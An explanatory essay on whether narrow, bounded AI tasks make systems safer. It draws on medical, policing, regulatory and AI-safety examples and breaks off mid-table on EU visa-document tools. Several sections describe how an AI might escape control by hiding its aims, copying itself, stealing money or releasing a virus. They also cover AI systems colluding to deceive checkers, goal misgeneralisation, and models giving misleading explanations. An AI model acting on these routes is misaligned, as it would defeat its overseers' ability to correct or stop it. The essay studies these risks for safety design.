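# Does a Bounded Task Make an AI System Safe?

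## What it means to bound a task, and what would count as safety

A bounded task is a job with stated limits on what an AI system should do, which inputs it should receive, and which outputs or actions it may produce. Much of the AI in hospitals, cars and factories works within such limits. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, will instead attempt almost any task described in ordinary language. Many engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers think bounding a task makes a system safer, but they disagree about how much and why. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "bounded" for different kinds of limits and "safe" for protection from different kinds of harm.

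### Four things to bound

Transpara is a program that marks suspected cancers on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer. It gives each marked spot a score from 1 to 100 and the whole exam a score from 1 to 10. The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical built it around neural networks trained on a large collection of images showing biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) cleared version 2.1.0 for sale in November 2024.

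The mammography program's *stated purpose* is to serve as a "concurrent reading aid". A physician interprets the mammogram and may consult the program before, during or after looking at the images. The label warns against basing decisions on the program's analysis alone. Regulators call this stated purpose the intended use, which covers the purpose, users, and patients or conditions for which a maker offers a product and a regulator reviews it.

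A system's *abilities* are what it can do, regardless of its label. Transpara turns breast images into marks and scores. No request would get it to write a letter or computer code, because ScreenPoint never trained it to produce either. Transpara is therefore a narrow system, meaning that its abilities, and not only its instructions, are limited to one task or domain.

Its *permissions* are the data, tools and actions that the surrounding software lets it use. Transpara runs on a separate processing unit. The unit accepts mammograms in the standard medical image format and sends the results to a workstation or a hospital archive, but this setup gives Transpara no way to order a biopsy.

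The *conditions of use* are the circumstances in which all this should happen: X-ray machines from a list of compatible models, physicians qualified to read such exams, and women who have come for screening. Engineers of automated vehicles call such conditions the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they design a vehicle to work in.

A limit on any one of these does not imply a limit on the others. Between versions 1.7.2 and 2.1.0 of Transpara, ScreenPoint expanded the system's abilities by revising the algorithms and adding a comparison with a woman's earlier exams, but the stated purpose hardly changed. That purpose is also narrower than the abilities. It covers screening, but ScreenPoint's own tests included nearly 4,000 diagnostic exams, which doctors order to look into a symptom or an earlier finding, and the company reported no deviation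 in performance on them.

A system's permissions can change just as easily while its abilities stay the same. Suppose a hospital connected Transpara to its appointment system, so that a woman with a low score was sent an all-clear letter and no physician looked at her images. The program's abilities and error rate would stay the same, but nobody would be there to catch a cancer it missed.

The gap between a product's stated purpose and what it can do is widest when a company sells a general-purpose model as a product with a single function, such as a police tool that summarises witness statements. The product offers one task, but the model keeps its wider abilities. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in British policing, Relins and Birks (2026) distinguish the model (the trained artefact) from the system that a developer builds around it. They argue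 that every such system inherits the model's open-ended scope, including bespoke tools whose packaging makes them look purpose-built. The witness-statement tool's stated purpose may therefore be as narrow as Transpara's, but the tool might do other things if someone fed it unusual text, and what it could access depends on the permissions its developer chose.

### Safe from what

A safety property is a feature that limits the probability or severity of a named harm under stated conditions. The statement "Transpara is safe because it only handles mammograms" doesn't include a harm, conditions or a limit. A claim that the program misses no more than a certain share of cancers in women screened on compatible machines includes all three and can be checked. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sets the same standard for guarantees about AI. He defines a guarantee as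 a number for the probability of an event together with a reason to believe the number, as in industries that publish the mean time between failures of their equipment.

Safety engineers use the term assurance for evidence and argument, gathered before and during use, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Assurance is distinct from safety itself, and a bound might improve either. It might lower the chance of harm directly, as a speed limiter does on a lorry. Or it might only make that chance easier to measure, which is still useful because people can then decline to use a system if the measured risk is too high.

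As for the harm, at least three need separate treatment.

- *Error* is a wrong output or action while people are using the system in good faith. Transpara overlooks a tumour, or flags healthy tissue.
- *Misuse* is a person deliberately turning the system to a harmful end.
- *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes.

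The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks in nearly the same way. It treats malicious use separately, groups unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions, and adds "systemic" risks such as effects on jobs. Users intend neither kind of malfunction, so the grouping makes sense, but it is less helpful for judging a bounded task because a bound can do a great deal to prevent loss of control and very little to prevent unreliability. Transpara will make errors as long as hospitals use it, but it has no means of resisting a technician who switches it off, and a criminal would have little use for it.

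Some narrow systems are a concern because people could misuse them. Aguirre generally favours narrow AI, but says an expert system in virology should probably face stricter regulation "even if narrow and passive". A program that only helped design viruses would have a tightly bounded task, but the task itself would make it dangerous.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's exception is part of a wider scheme that sorts AI systems along three dimensions and gives a rough test for whether a system is "strong" on each.

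| Dimension | Test for "strong" | Strong, according to Aguirre | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Carries out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight | Autonomous vehicles, financial trading bots | Image classifiers, the language model GPT-4 |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, performs tasks its makers did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4 | Autonomous vehicles, image generators, the protein-structure program AlphaFold |
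| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range) | AlphaFold, the reasoning model o3 | GPT-4, the voice assistant Siri |

A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but low generality and intelligence. It can work unsupervised for an afternoon, doing a single task without much insight. It might injure someone's foot, which would be a serious error, but it won't escape human control in any sense that matters. An automated car that drove better than any person would be intelligent as well as autonomous, but there would still be little reason to fear loss of control because it would lack generality. Transpara, a kind of image classifier, has low autonomy, low generality and perhaps strong intelligence at its single task.

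Aguirre thinks the most acute dangers come from systems that are strong on all three dimensions at once, and the proposed rules get stricter with each dimension on which a system is strong. A system can still be unsafe without being strong on all three. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can take off a hand, but people know how to manage that kind of danger.

The scheme also helps classify the four limits from the mammography example. A limit on abilities restricts generality, and a limit on permissions restricts autonomy, since a system cannot act through tools it does not have. A stated purpose does not by itself restrict any of the three, because it is an instruction to people and its effect depends on how closely they follow it.

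Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, had earlier proposed a similar framework, with levels of performance, generality and autonomy. None of these dimensions has an agreed unit, and generality is the hardest to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes image generators as general-purpose AI. It also includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts many kinds of molecular structure, because developers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Aguirre lists image generators and AlphaFold as systems without strong generality. Both classifications are defensible, so "narrow" is better understood as a matter of degree, and a claim that a system is safe because it is narrow should specify how narrow it is.

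### A simple sum for errors

For error, though not for the other two harms, a little arithmetic shows what a bound can and cannot do. Let *p* be the share of inputs that fall inside the scope for which developers built and tested a system, *e_in* the error rate on those inputs, and *e_out* the error rate on the rest. Then:

total error rate = *p* × *e_in* + (1 − *p*) × *e_out*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of inputs are inside the scope, and that the system gets 2% of those wrong and 30% of the rest. The inputs inside the scope contribute 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 percentage points to the error rate and those outside contribute 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5, for a total of 3.4%. A test limited to inputs inside the scope would give an error rate of 2%. The 5% of inputs that should never have reached the system cause about 44% of its errors.

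The total error rate depends heavily on *p*, the share of inputs inside the scope, which the maker does not control. If *p* falls from 95% to 80% and the system stays the same, the total rises from 3.4% to 7.6%, and nearly four-fifths of the errors come from inputs outside the scope. With these error rates, outside inputs cause most of the errors once they exceed 6.25% of all inputs. Halving *e_in* to 1% lowers the original 3.4% only to about 2.5%. Rejecting every input outside the scope would lower it to 1.9% of all inputs, but the rejected 5% would need to be handled some other way.

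People are least likely to know *e_out*, because developers test mainly on the kind of data they expect. They also tend to learn late that *p* has changed. A common cause of that change is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a clinic may replace its X-ray machine or begin to serve an older population. Every patient may still fit the wording on the label, so the scope in the formula has to be the scope that the tests covered, which can be smaller than the stated one.

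The formula also describes only the system, but Transpara's stated purpose is for use with a physician who also looks at the images. The number of errors that reach a patient therefore depends on how many the physician catches. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag, makes physicians catch fewer errors.

The severity of errors matters as much as their frequency. In ScreenPoint's tests on two-dimensional mammograms, a sensitive setting found 97.4% of cancers and wrongly flagged 30% of cancer-free exams, while a strict setting found 80.8% and wrongly flagged only 3%. Most women at screening have no cancer, so the strict setting would make far fewer errors in total, even though it misses about seven times as many cancers. A better measure would weight each kind of error by the harm it does. If errors outside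 the scope in the invented example did three times as much harm on average as errors inside it, they would account for about 70% of the total harm, though they make up only 44% of the errors.

None of this applies to misuse. Someone who wants to do harm can choose every input from outside the scope, so an average over ordinary use means very little. The formula fits loss of control even less well, because a single irreversible event would matter more than any error rate.

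People disagree about bounded tasks mostly because they differ on which of these harms and limits to put first. Sceptics hold that the bound exists mainly on paper, and that calling a system narrow makes its users and overseers less careful. A middle view, which Relins and Birks set out in detail, is that a fixed task helps because it makes testing possible and lets people establish who is accountable for a decision. The most optimistic view is that systems with bounded tasks lack what they would need to escape human control. This view is associated with Aguirre and with Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of task-specific services. Some who hold it want developers to build only systems with bounded tasks.

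## The case that narrow systems lack the means to escape human control

An AI system would have a lot to do before it escaped human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system might escape by carrying out a complex plan over a long period. The system would hide its aims until the plan was workable. It would break into other computers and copy itself onto them, so that its operators could not easily switch it off. It might also steal money, perhaps from cryptocurrency wallets, and use it to influence people.

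The case for narrow systems starts from the length of that list. It has three premises:

1. Seizing power and keeping it takes many abilities together, including long-range planning, persuasion, computer intrusion and the acquisition of money and machines.
2. A narrow system lacks most of these abilities.
3. When a narrow system fails, the harm therefore stays within its task, and people can stop it.

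If all this is right, people will not lose control of a narrow system. This conclusion covers only loss of control, so a system could satisfy every premise and still be wrong half the time.

An AI system more clearly needs many abilities to take power than to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues also imagine an AI system that secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus. Even if another AI system designed a vaccine immediately, clinical trials and manufacturing would take months or years, and many people could die in the meantime. Such an attack requires fewer abilities than ruling the world afterwards, and a human accomplice could supply some of those the system lacks.

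A narrow system's failures are "local" only in the sense that they are limited in kind, and they can still be large. A program that balanced a whole country's electricity supply would be narrow, yet one bad decision could cause a national blackout. Engineers could still disconnect the program, so they would not have lost control of it.

Almost by definition, a narrow system lacks most of the abilities it would need to escape human control. Whether a useful system can be that narrow is an open question. The main proposals differ on this, largely because they remove different things from the system.

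### Taking away the power to act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the case in 2012. He was replying to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), whose researchers expected advanced AI to be a general agent that would act on its own to reshape the world. Karnofsky thought "tool AI" was more likely and much safer. Mateusz quotes the proposal at length in *Bounded AI might be viable*.

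A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool shows it to a person, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Google Maps, for example, ranks routes but does not drive the car. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky expected that they could keep even a very capable system as a tool.

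Tool AI does not have to be narrow. It could know a great deal about persuasion or computer security, so the premise about missing abilities does little to show that it is safe. The argument for its safety relies on the premise that people can stop the harm, because nothing large happens until a person who understands its recommendation acts on it.

That protection is weak if the system can talk people into things. Drexler offers a partial answer. If developers optimise advice for its actual results, they favour advice that manipulates the client into accepting it. They can instead optimise for the results that would follow *if* the client took the recommended action, so that manipulation brings no advantage. Drexler adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

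Mateusz lists the standard objections to tool AI. Agents are more useful than tools in many fields, so owners have a reason to break the rule limiting them to tools, or to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. A capable enough tool might also turn itself into an agent.

### Taking away open-ended aims

Drexler proposes a large collection of services as an alternative to a single general agent, each performing a task with bounded resources in a bounded time. He calls the services comprehensive because together they could perform any task, including developing new services.

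Machine translation is the model case. The system receives a text, returns a text and stops. To translate very well, it might need to know psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and Drexler does not object to it knowing all of them at a superhuman level. This departs considerably from the argument above, because Drexler's translator may have many of the abilities that escape requires but has no aim that would lead it to use them.

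The reasoning begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a brilliant system might have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that such a system might equally well have a very small goal. Another well-known argument holds that agents with different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Drexler replies that this is true of goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. A system translating a paragraph into French, for example, has no use for more computers next year.

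Training a system harder also does not necessarily widen what it can do. Engineers who optimise a car for racing make it worse at carrying passengers. Drexler expects the same of AI when developers limit the objective in space, time and scope, and penalise both resource use and effects outside the task. The translator would also not contain the machinery for improving translators, since a separate service would do that work.

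A system given a bounded task may still learn a different aim from the one its developers intended. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent in a video game received a reward only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a different aim even though its task was tightly bounded. The mistake did no harm because the agent could only play the game, which seems a good reason to limit abilities as well as aims.

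Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to limit what an AI system knows. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of compactness.) Developers would compress a general learning system into the smallest version that could still learn. They would remove vocabulary, for instance, because it takes up space and is easy to teach again. They would then teach each copy only what its speciality required. A system that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn mechanics and aerodynamics but not language or politics.

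Such a system could not use reasoning alone to work out missing knowledge that depends on historical accident, such as the meanings of Chinese words. Developers could also return the system to a saved state after each job, so that it did not accumulate information from its work. But Drexler concedes that it is hard to judge how much a very intelligent system might infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. By 2019 he treated limited knowledge as one safeguard among several, since tasks like translation require broad knowledge.

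### Keeping the dangerous combination apart

Aguirre would rule out only systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once. He would allow many others, including narrow experts and highly intelligent general "oracles" that only answer questions.

Bengio and colleagues have a similar scheme with different components, which they call the three "pillars" of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, which includes knowledge. They treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence, whereas Aguirre treats it as a separate dimension. They hold that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

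Both schemes assume that a system needs several properties at once to escape human control. If that is true, developers can remove one and keep the rest. But each property comes in degrees, so removing one means reducing it below some level, and nobody knows what that level is. Bengio and colleagues seem to take this problem seriously, because the question-answering system they propose has no goals and also has very few affordances, although by their own argument one restriction would be enough.

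Bengio and colleagues also consider narrow systems that act, such as driving software and robots for drug discovery. Developers could train such an agent on a limited dataset and confine its actions to its field. If the field involved no expertise in persuasion or hacking, they think there could be strong assurances that the agent could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. They warn, however, that a self-preserving agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself, and that several agents with complementary skills might collude. They consider systems that are not agents the safest kind.

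An automated car that drove better than any person would be a narrow agent of this kind. Its skill at steering and braking would not help it persuade people or break into computers, and it would have very few other skills.

But it may be hard to keep the car that narrow. Aguirre observes that fairly small systems can drive fairly reliably, but that driving reliably enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the world. Developers might therefore broaden the system to reduce its errors, which would weaken the argument that it could not escape. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that, more generally, pushing very hard on any one of the three dimensions tends to raise the others. Bengio and colleagues' explanation is that learning systems benefit greatly from exposure to many kinds of tasks and knowledge, which is why the leading ones are general.

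### Limiting the effects

Mateusz, who wrote the post on bounded AI at the research group Convergence Analysis, defines a bounded AI system by its effects, which may be large but must stay within a chosen domain and obey certain constraints there. Mateusz then considers which abilities such a system could have, hoping to find a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are capable enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence but lack the combinations of abilities that would make their effects unlimited and impossible to interrupt. Mateusz calls the zone's existence a conjecture.

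The post sets out four questions to answer before anyone deploys such a system. They ask how large its effects could be and whether people could interrupt them, first inside the domain and then outside it. One of its examples is a laboratory assistant that searches the literature for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids, which are miniature organs grown from cells. For that assistant, the answers might look like this:

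| | How large could the effects be? | Could people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | A reaction damages equipment, or a promising drug turns out to be harmful | A trusted person or a non-AI program checks every experiment before it runs |
| Outside the domain | Small, if the assistant cannot manipulate people or copy itself to other computers | Long trials on animals and people come before any wider use of the drug |

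The "if" in the lower row explains why the post lists abilities the assistant must not have. The assistant needs to understand the relevant papers, use search tools, turn what it finds into a chemical search, and design and correct experiments. It must not have a good model of human psychology and social dynamics, or know enough computer engineering to replicate itself or escape the laboratory's machines. The proposal uses the whole argument, since the list specifies which abilities the assistant must lack, and the checks on experiments are meant to ensure that people can stop whatever goes wrong.

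The two lists look separable for the laboratory assistant, since a chemist doesn't need much skill at persuasion. They look much less separable for another of the post's examples, an agent that must be good at software engineering but unable to insert vulnerabilities on purpose or copy itself elsewhere. Programmers who can fix a security hole generally also know how to create one.

Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the useful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones, and says that such domains are common. Medical research is one of the examples, so even the laboratory assistant is less clearly safe than its two lists suggest. In these domains, safety depends mostly on people being able to interrupt the system. Harmful effects must become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and the people watching must know the domain well enough to notice them. For this reason, Mateusz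 rules out using bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, though it might take on subtasks that people can check.

A commenter under the post raised a different objection, which applies to every proposal here. Even if bounded systems are safe, progress will continue, and many developers will soon be able to build unbounded ones. Building narrow systems doesn't prevent that. Aguirre's answer is to legally cap the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. Drexler relies more on incentives, arguing that a general agent would offer its builders little that a full range of services could not.

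### What AlphaFold proves

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, is the usual example of a successful narrow system. Aguirre and Mateusz both cite it, and Bengio and colleagues list protein structure among the fields where narrow systems already significantly outperform people. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. Biologists find it very useful, and nobody has reason to fear that it will resist being switched off.

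AlphaFold is a narrow system that produces superhuman results in science. It is a counterexample to the common objection that narrow systems will always be too weak to matter and that such results require a general system.

It is less clear how much of the other work people want from AI could be done in the same way. Predicting a protein's structure is an unusually tidy problem, with a well-defined input and output and a large stock of structures that experimenters had already worked out. Running a hospital or negotiating a contract is a much less tidy problem.

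AlphaFold is also poor evidence about narrow *agents*. It lacks general abilities, goals in the world and the means to act there, so the absence of any one of these could explain why it is harmless. The automated car is more informative, because it acts in the world and still doesn't threaten human control. Mateusz is suitably cautious about AlphaFold, claiming only that it will not cause an existential catastrophe "on its own". Most of the remaining disagreement is about cases where that condition doesn't hold.

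### From bounded parts to a bounded whole

The case for narrow systems shows, at most, that no single service has every ability needed to escape. A group of services could still have them all between them. One service might plan projects, another write persuasive messages, another probe networks for weaknesses and another trade shares. Together they would have all four abilities listed in the first premise, even though each service had only one.

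Drexler noted in 2015 that developers might compose "safe components to build risky systems". Narrow specialists are of limited use alone, so people will combine them, as they combine human specialists in engineering teams, and the resulting systems can have extraordinarily broad capabilities.

Drexler gave a fuller reply in 2019, arguing that a collection of services with all the necessary abilities is still not an agent that has them. Something would have to direct the services towards a common end, and nothing guarantees that. Even if each service behaves like a perfectly rational agent with its own goal, there is no standard way to combine those goals into one for the group. The services may compete, or one may have the job of criticising another. A client can also consult one service and then its rival, which would make no sense if the two were one agent. Some services are fixed functions,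 which return an output for each input and cannot negotiate.

According to Drexler, separate systems can more easily collude to deceive people when they are few and similar, when they deal with one another repeatedly and can see each other's actions, and when the plan can still work if one of them defects. Developers can make collusion harder by having several different systems propose answers and several others criticise them, giving each system only the information its job requires, and letting none of them remember earlier rounds.

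AI systems that check answers for deception are more effective as a group when they differ from one another. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If the critics are independent, the answer gets past all of them with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are ten copies of one model that succeed or fail together, the probability is 70%, the same as with a single critic. For a company that built all its services on the same general-purpose model, the probability might be much closer to 70% than to 3%.

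Bengio and colleagues are more worried about collusion. They argue that it is rational for two AI systems to cooperate against people's interests if this makes their goals easier to achieve, so no programmer has to build collusion in. They include narrow agents in this warning, and they think collusion may come naturally to instances of the same system because they would share the same goals.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Drexler has in mind services that do a job and keep no memory of it, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned with agents that have lasting goals. The main question is which of these systems people will build. An agent with narrow abilities can still work on a project for a week, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents, and such an agent meets few of Drexler's conditions for making collusion difficult.

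Drexler allows that a group of services could become dangerous. People could deliberately combine services into a general agent, or use them to develop one. Agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally as services interact. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and says that systems built to pursue an open-ended goal, such as making money, pose particularly difficult problems.

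Drexler compares a world of AI services to the global economy, which acquires resources and improves its technology although nobody directs it as a whole. He argues that such a system has no will, which seems right. But people can still find it very hard to stop or redirect an economy, so the absence of a single agent does not necessarily mean that humans are in control.

So bounded parts do not guarantee a bounded whole, and Drexler's reply shows only that the whole need not become an agent. Whether it does depends on how people connect the parts. Mateusz points out that developers can widen a model's abilities by adding software that lets it act, or narrow them by adding monitoring. Aguirre accepts that a composite system could be both highly general and highly capable, and would rely on its design to keep it under control. In that design, no component would come close to general, autonomous,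 expert-level AI, people would make the important decisions, and the components would communicate in a form that people could follow, even where a less intelligible form would be more efficient.

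## The case that narrow systems can be tested and held to account

People who worry more about error than about loss of control argue only that a narrow task lets people find out whether a system is safe enough and decide who is accountable if it is not. They do not claim that the narrow task itself makes the system safe.

The usual standards in official guidance on AI are accuracy, absence of bias, explainability and accountability. Relins and Birks argue that developers complete much of the work needed to meet all four while building a narrow system, and that open-ended output undermines each one.

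A narrow police tool might take the details of a missing-person report and label the case high-risk or low-risk. A general-purpose model might instead write a page about the same case for the officer in charge.

### Accuracy and bias

Before developers can build the labelling tool, they have to decide what counts as a correct answer. They gather old cases with known outcomes and adjust the program until its labels match those outcomes as closely as possible. They then run it on cases they did not use to adjust it, and count as mistakes the people it labelled high-risk who came home unharmed and the people it labelled low-risk who came to harm.

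Suppose a narrow system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 10%. If the test cases resemble those it will handle in use, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 8% to 12%.

Anyone who can count a system's mistakes can also count them by group. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 test cases, with 72 mistakes in the 900 cases that concern white people and 28 in the 100 that concern black people. The overall error rate is 10%, but the rate is 8% for white people and 28% for black people. The 28% is less certain because it comes from only 100 cases, but the true rate is still likely to be at least 20%. Developers can then check whether the training data include too few black people, give those cases more weight, or train the system with a limit on the gap between the two rates.

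All of this depends on which outcome developers choose to measure. Police records leave out harm that nobody reported, so a tool could match the records closely and still misjudge who is in danger. A fixed task makes such a flaw easier to find because the developers had to write down what they counted as harm.

A written page can't be checked against a correct answer the way a label can. Two good pages about the same case might not share a sentence. A page could also mislead by leaving out that the missing person had stopped taking medication, even if every statement on it were true. Relins and Birks describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning that nobody has a precise enough definition of the quality they want to measure. They cite an experiment in which Rein (2025) gave general-purpose models programming tasks with automatic checks. Code that passed the checks was often still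 unfit for use.

Bias also becomes harder to count. A model might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed" without making a factual error about either. Someone would have to read many pages closely to notice the pattern, and do so again when the supplier updated the model. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed standard tests for explicit prejudice still associated race with criminality and weapons.

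Relins and Birks probably overstate how much is lost. Experienced officers could grade case summaries against a list of required facts, much as examiners grade essays. Such grading is slow, and the graders will sometimes disagree, but it produces evidence. The loss also comes more from the open-ended output than from the general-purpose model. A general-purpose model that had to answer "high-risk" or "low-risk" could take the same 1,000-case test as the narrow tool, although Relins and Birks insist that assurance should depend on the model, however narrowly it is packaged.

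### Explanation and responsibility

The labelling tool uses a fixed set of inputs, such as the person's age, the time of day and any earlier disappearances. Developers can change one input at a time and see whether the label changes. They can also choose a model simple enough for people to read directly. Either method may expose a bad pattern before the police start using the tool, such as a label that depends on which station took the report.

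Nobody can satisfactorily explain how a large language model reached a particular answer. The model has hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and a police force that rents a commercial model over the internet cannot inspect them. The model will produce reasons for whatever it has written, but these may be worse than having none. Relins and Birks cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that such reasons often leave out the factors that determined the answer.

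Responsibility is easier to assign when the output is small. If the tool labels a case low-risk and an officer decides not to send a search team, the case file can record both the label and the officer's decision. Developers can list the uses they have validated and the weaknesses they know of, and the police force can name the person accountable for decisions based on the label.

The program's written page contains some of the analysis the officer would otherwise have done, and it reads like a message from a colleague. Good prose is a poor guide to whether the analysis is right. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which Relins and Birks cite, 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 participants. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Relins and Birks doubt that human review can make up for this.

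A bounded output makes it possible to assign responsibility, but somebody still has to assign it. The supplier, the force and the officer may each assume that one of the others has checked the tool.

### The work of building a narrow tool

Relins and Birks also argue that narrow AI is difficult to build because it requires good labelled data and specialist engineers. Organisations therefore build relatively few systems, which gives regulators and independent researchers a reasonable chance of keeping up. Findings also accumulate, since researchers can learn about face matching in one city from a study of it in another.

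A new use of a general-purpose model may require only a prompt. The organisation can start using it without defining a correct answer or looking at any data. Safety work then becomes optional, and a busy police force may never do it.

This part of the case is the least secure, because it depends on narrow tools staying expensive to build. If they became cheap, each would still be as easy to test, but there might be far too many for anyone to audit.

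Relins and Birks recommend that police forces choose a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the necessary data, methods and expertise exist. They expect that forces will often lack such a tool because the data are missing, the task is too new or the cost is too high. In those cases, they say, a force should record why it needs a general-purpose model. They also recommend pausing operational police use of these models until researchers have developed ways to test them on particular policing tasks.

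### Safety belongs to the whole system

System safety engineers have a different reason for preferring narrow tools. They have studied accidents in software-based systems for decades, and their central claim is that no component is safe or unsafe by itself. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applied this claim to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which preceded the 2026 edition. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws mainly on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field.

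A system in this sense includes the software, its users, their instructions, the organisation and the surroundings. Dobbe criticises the report for treating safety largely as the reliability of a model's outputs. Reliability is not enough for safety, because a very accurate facial recognition program can help a government persecute a minority. Safety does not always require reliability either. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but these errors seldom lead to accidents because crews receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

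By this standard, the missing-person tool's 10% error rate measures its reliability. To judge its safety, an analyst would also need to know what officers do after a low-risk label, how soon they look at the case again, and whether a worried relative can get the label changed. Dobbe's argument therefore both supports and limits Relins and Birks's case, since a developer could test a narrow model thoroughly and still know little about how safe it is in use.

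The objection to generality comes from what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel, which restricts what a bridge designer can attempt. Developers therefore keep adding functions, and then more layers to fix the problems those functions cause, until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. More general systems also operate in more complex settings, which have their own hazards. And when companies build products on another company's model, the programmers are further from the people who know the hospital or factory where the product will be used.

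Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings need simpler models or other solutions. The argument is convincing about complexity, but a system with a narrow task can still be complex. Transpara, the mammography program, uses neural networks that are hard to interpret. Its narrow task does make the safety analysis manageable. A safety engineer can list most of the ways in which a physician, a mammogram and a score might combine to harm a patient, but nobody could make such a list for every use of a chatbot.

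### How American regulators use scope

The FDA already organises its reviews around a device's setting and purpose. Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the difference does not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. A device with a new intended use needs a different and usually more demanding review.

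Reviewers therefore need to know how well Transpara marks and scores screening mammograms for a physician who is also looking at them. If ScreenPoint wanted to sell it as a replacement for the physician, that would be a new intended use and would need new evidence, even if the software had not changed.

The FDA does not generally regulate how individual doctors practise medicine. A doctor may lawfully use a cleared device for another purpose, but the clearance is not evidence that the device works for that purpose.

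### The European exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The European Union's AI Act also bases many of its rules on a system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including policing, migration, education and employment. Systems intended for those uses are "high-risk", and their providers must meet requirements including accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

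Article 6(3) makes an exception. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system intended for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Any one of four conditions is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give examples of each:

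- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
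- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

A system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the four conditions and the profiling rule unchanged. Its additions to Article 6 concern the safety components of products. A provider who relies on the exemption must still document the reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database, although the registration form is now shorter. The amendment also postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to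 2 December 2027, so the duties that the exemption removes do not yet apply to any provider.

The two legal systems use scope in almost opposite ways. The FDA uses a device's stated purpose to decide what evidence the maker must supply, while under Article 6(3), a narrow task is a reason to require less. The argument that narrow systems are easier to test supports the American approach but not the European exemption, which rests on the separate idea that a narrow procedural system hardly influences the decision. That idea also needs evidence, yet the European Commission says that a provider judges for itself whether a condition is met, and that if it is, there is no further assessment of whether the system poses a risk.

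### A program that sorts visa documents

The draft guidelines include a program that handles the papers in visa applications. Small changes to its job would change its legal class:

| What the program does | Exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Files each document under "identity documents", "travel itinerary", "supporting evidence" or "translations" | Probably | The folders are fixed and the program does not assess the application |
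| Marks exact duplicates | Probably | It hides nothing from the officer |
| Flags incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Probably | The check is procedural |
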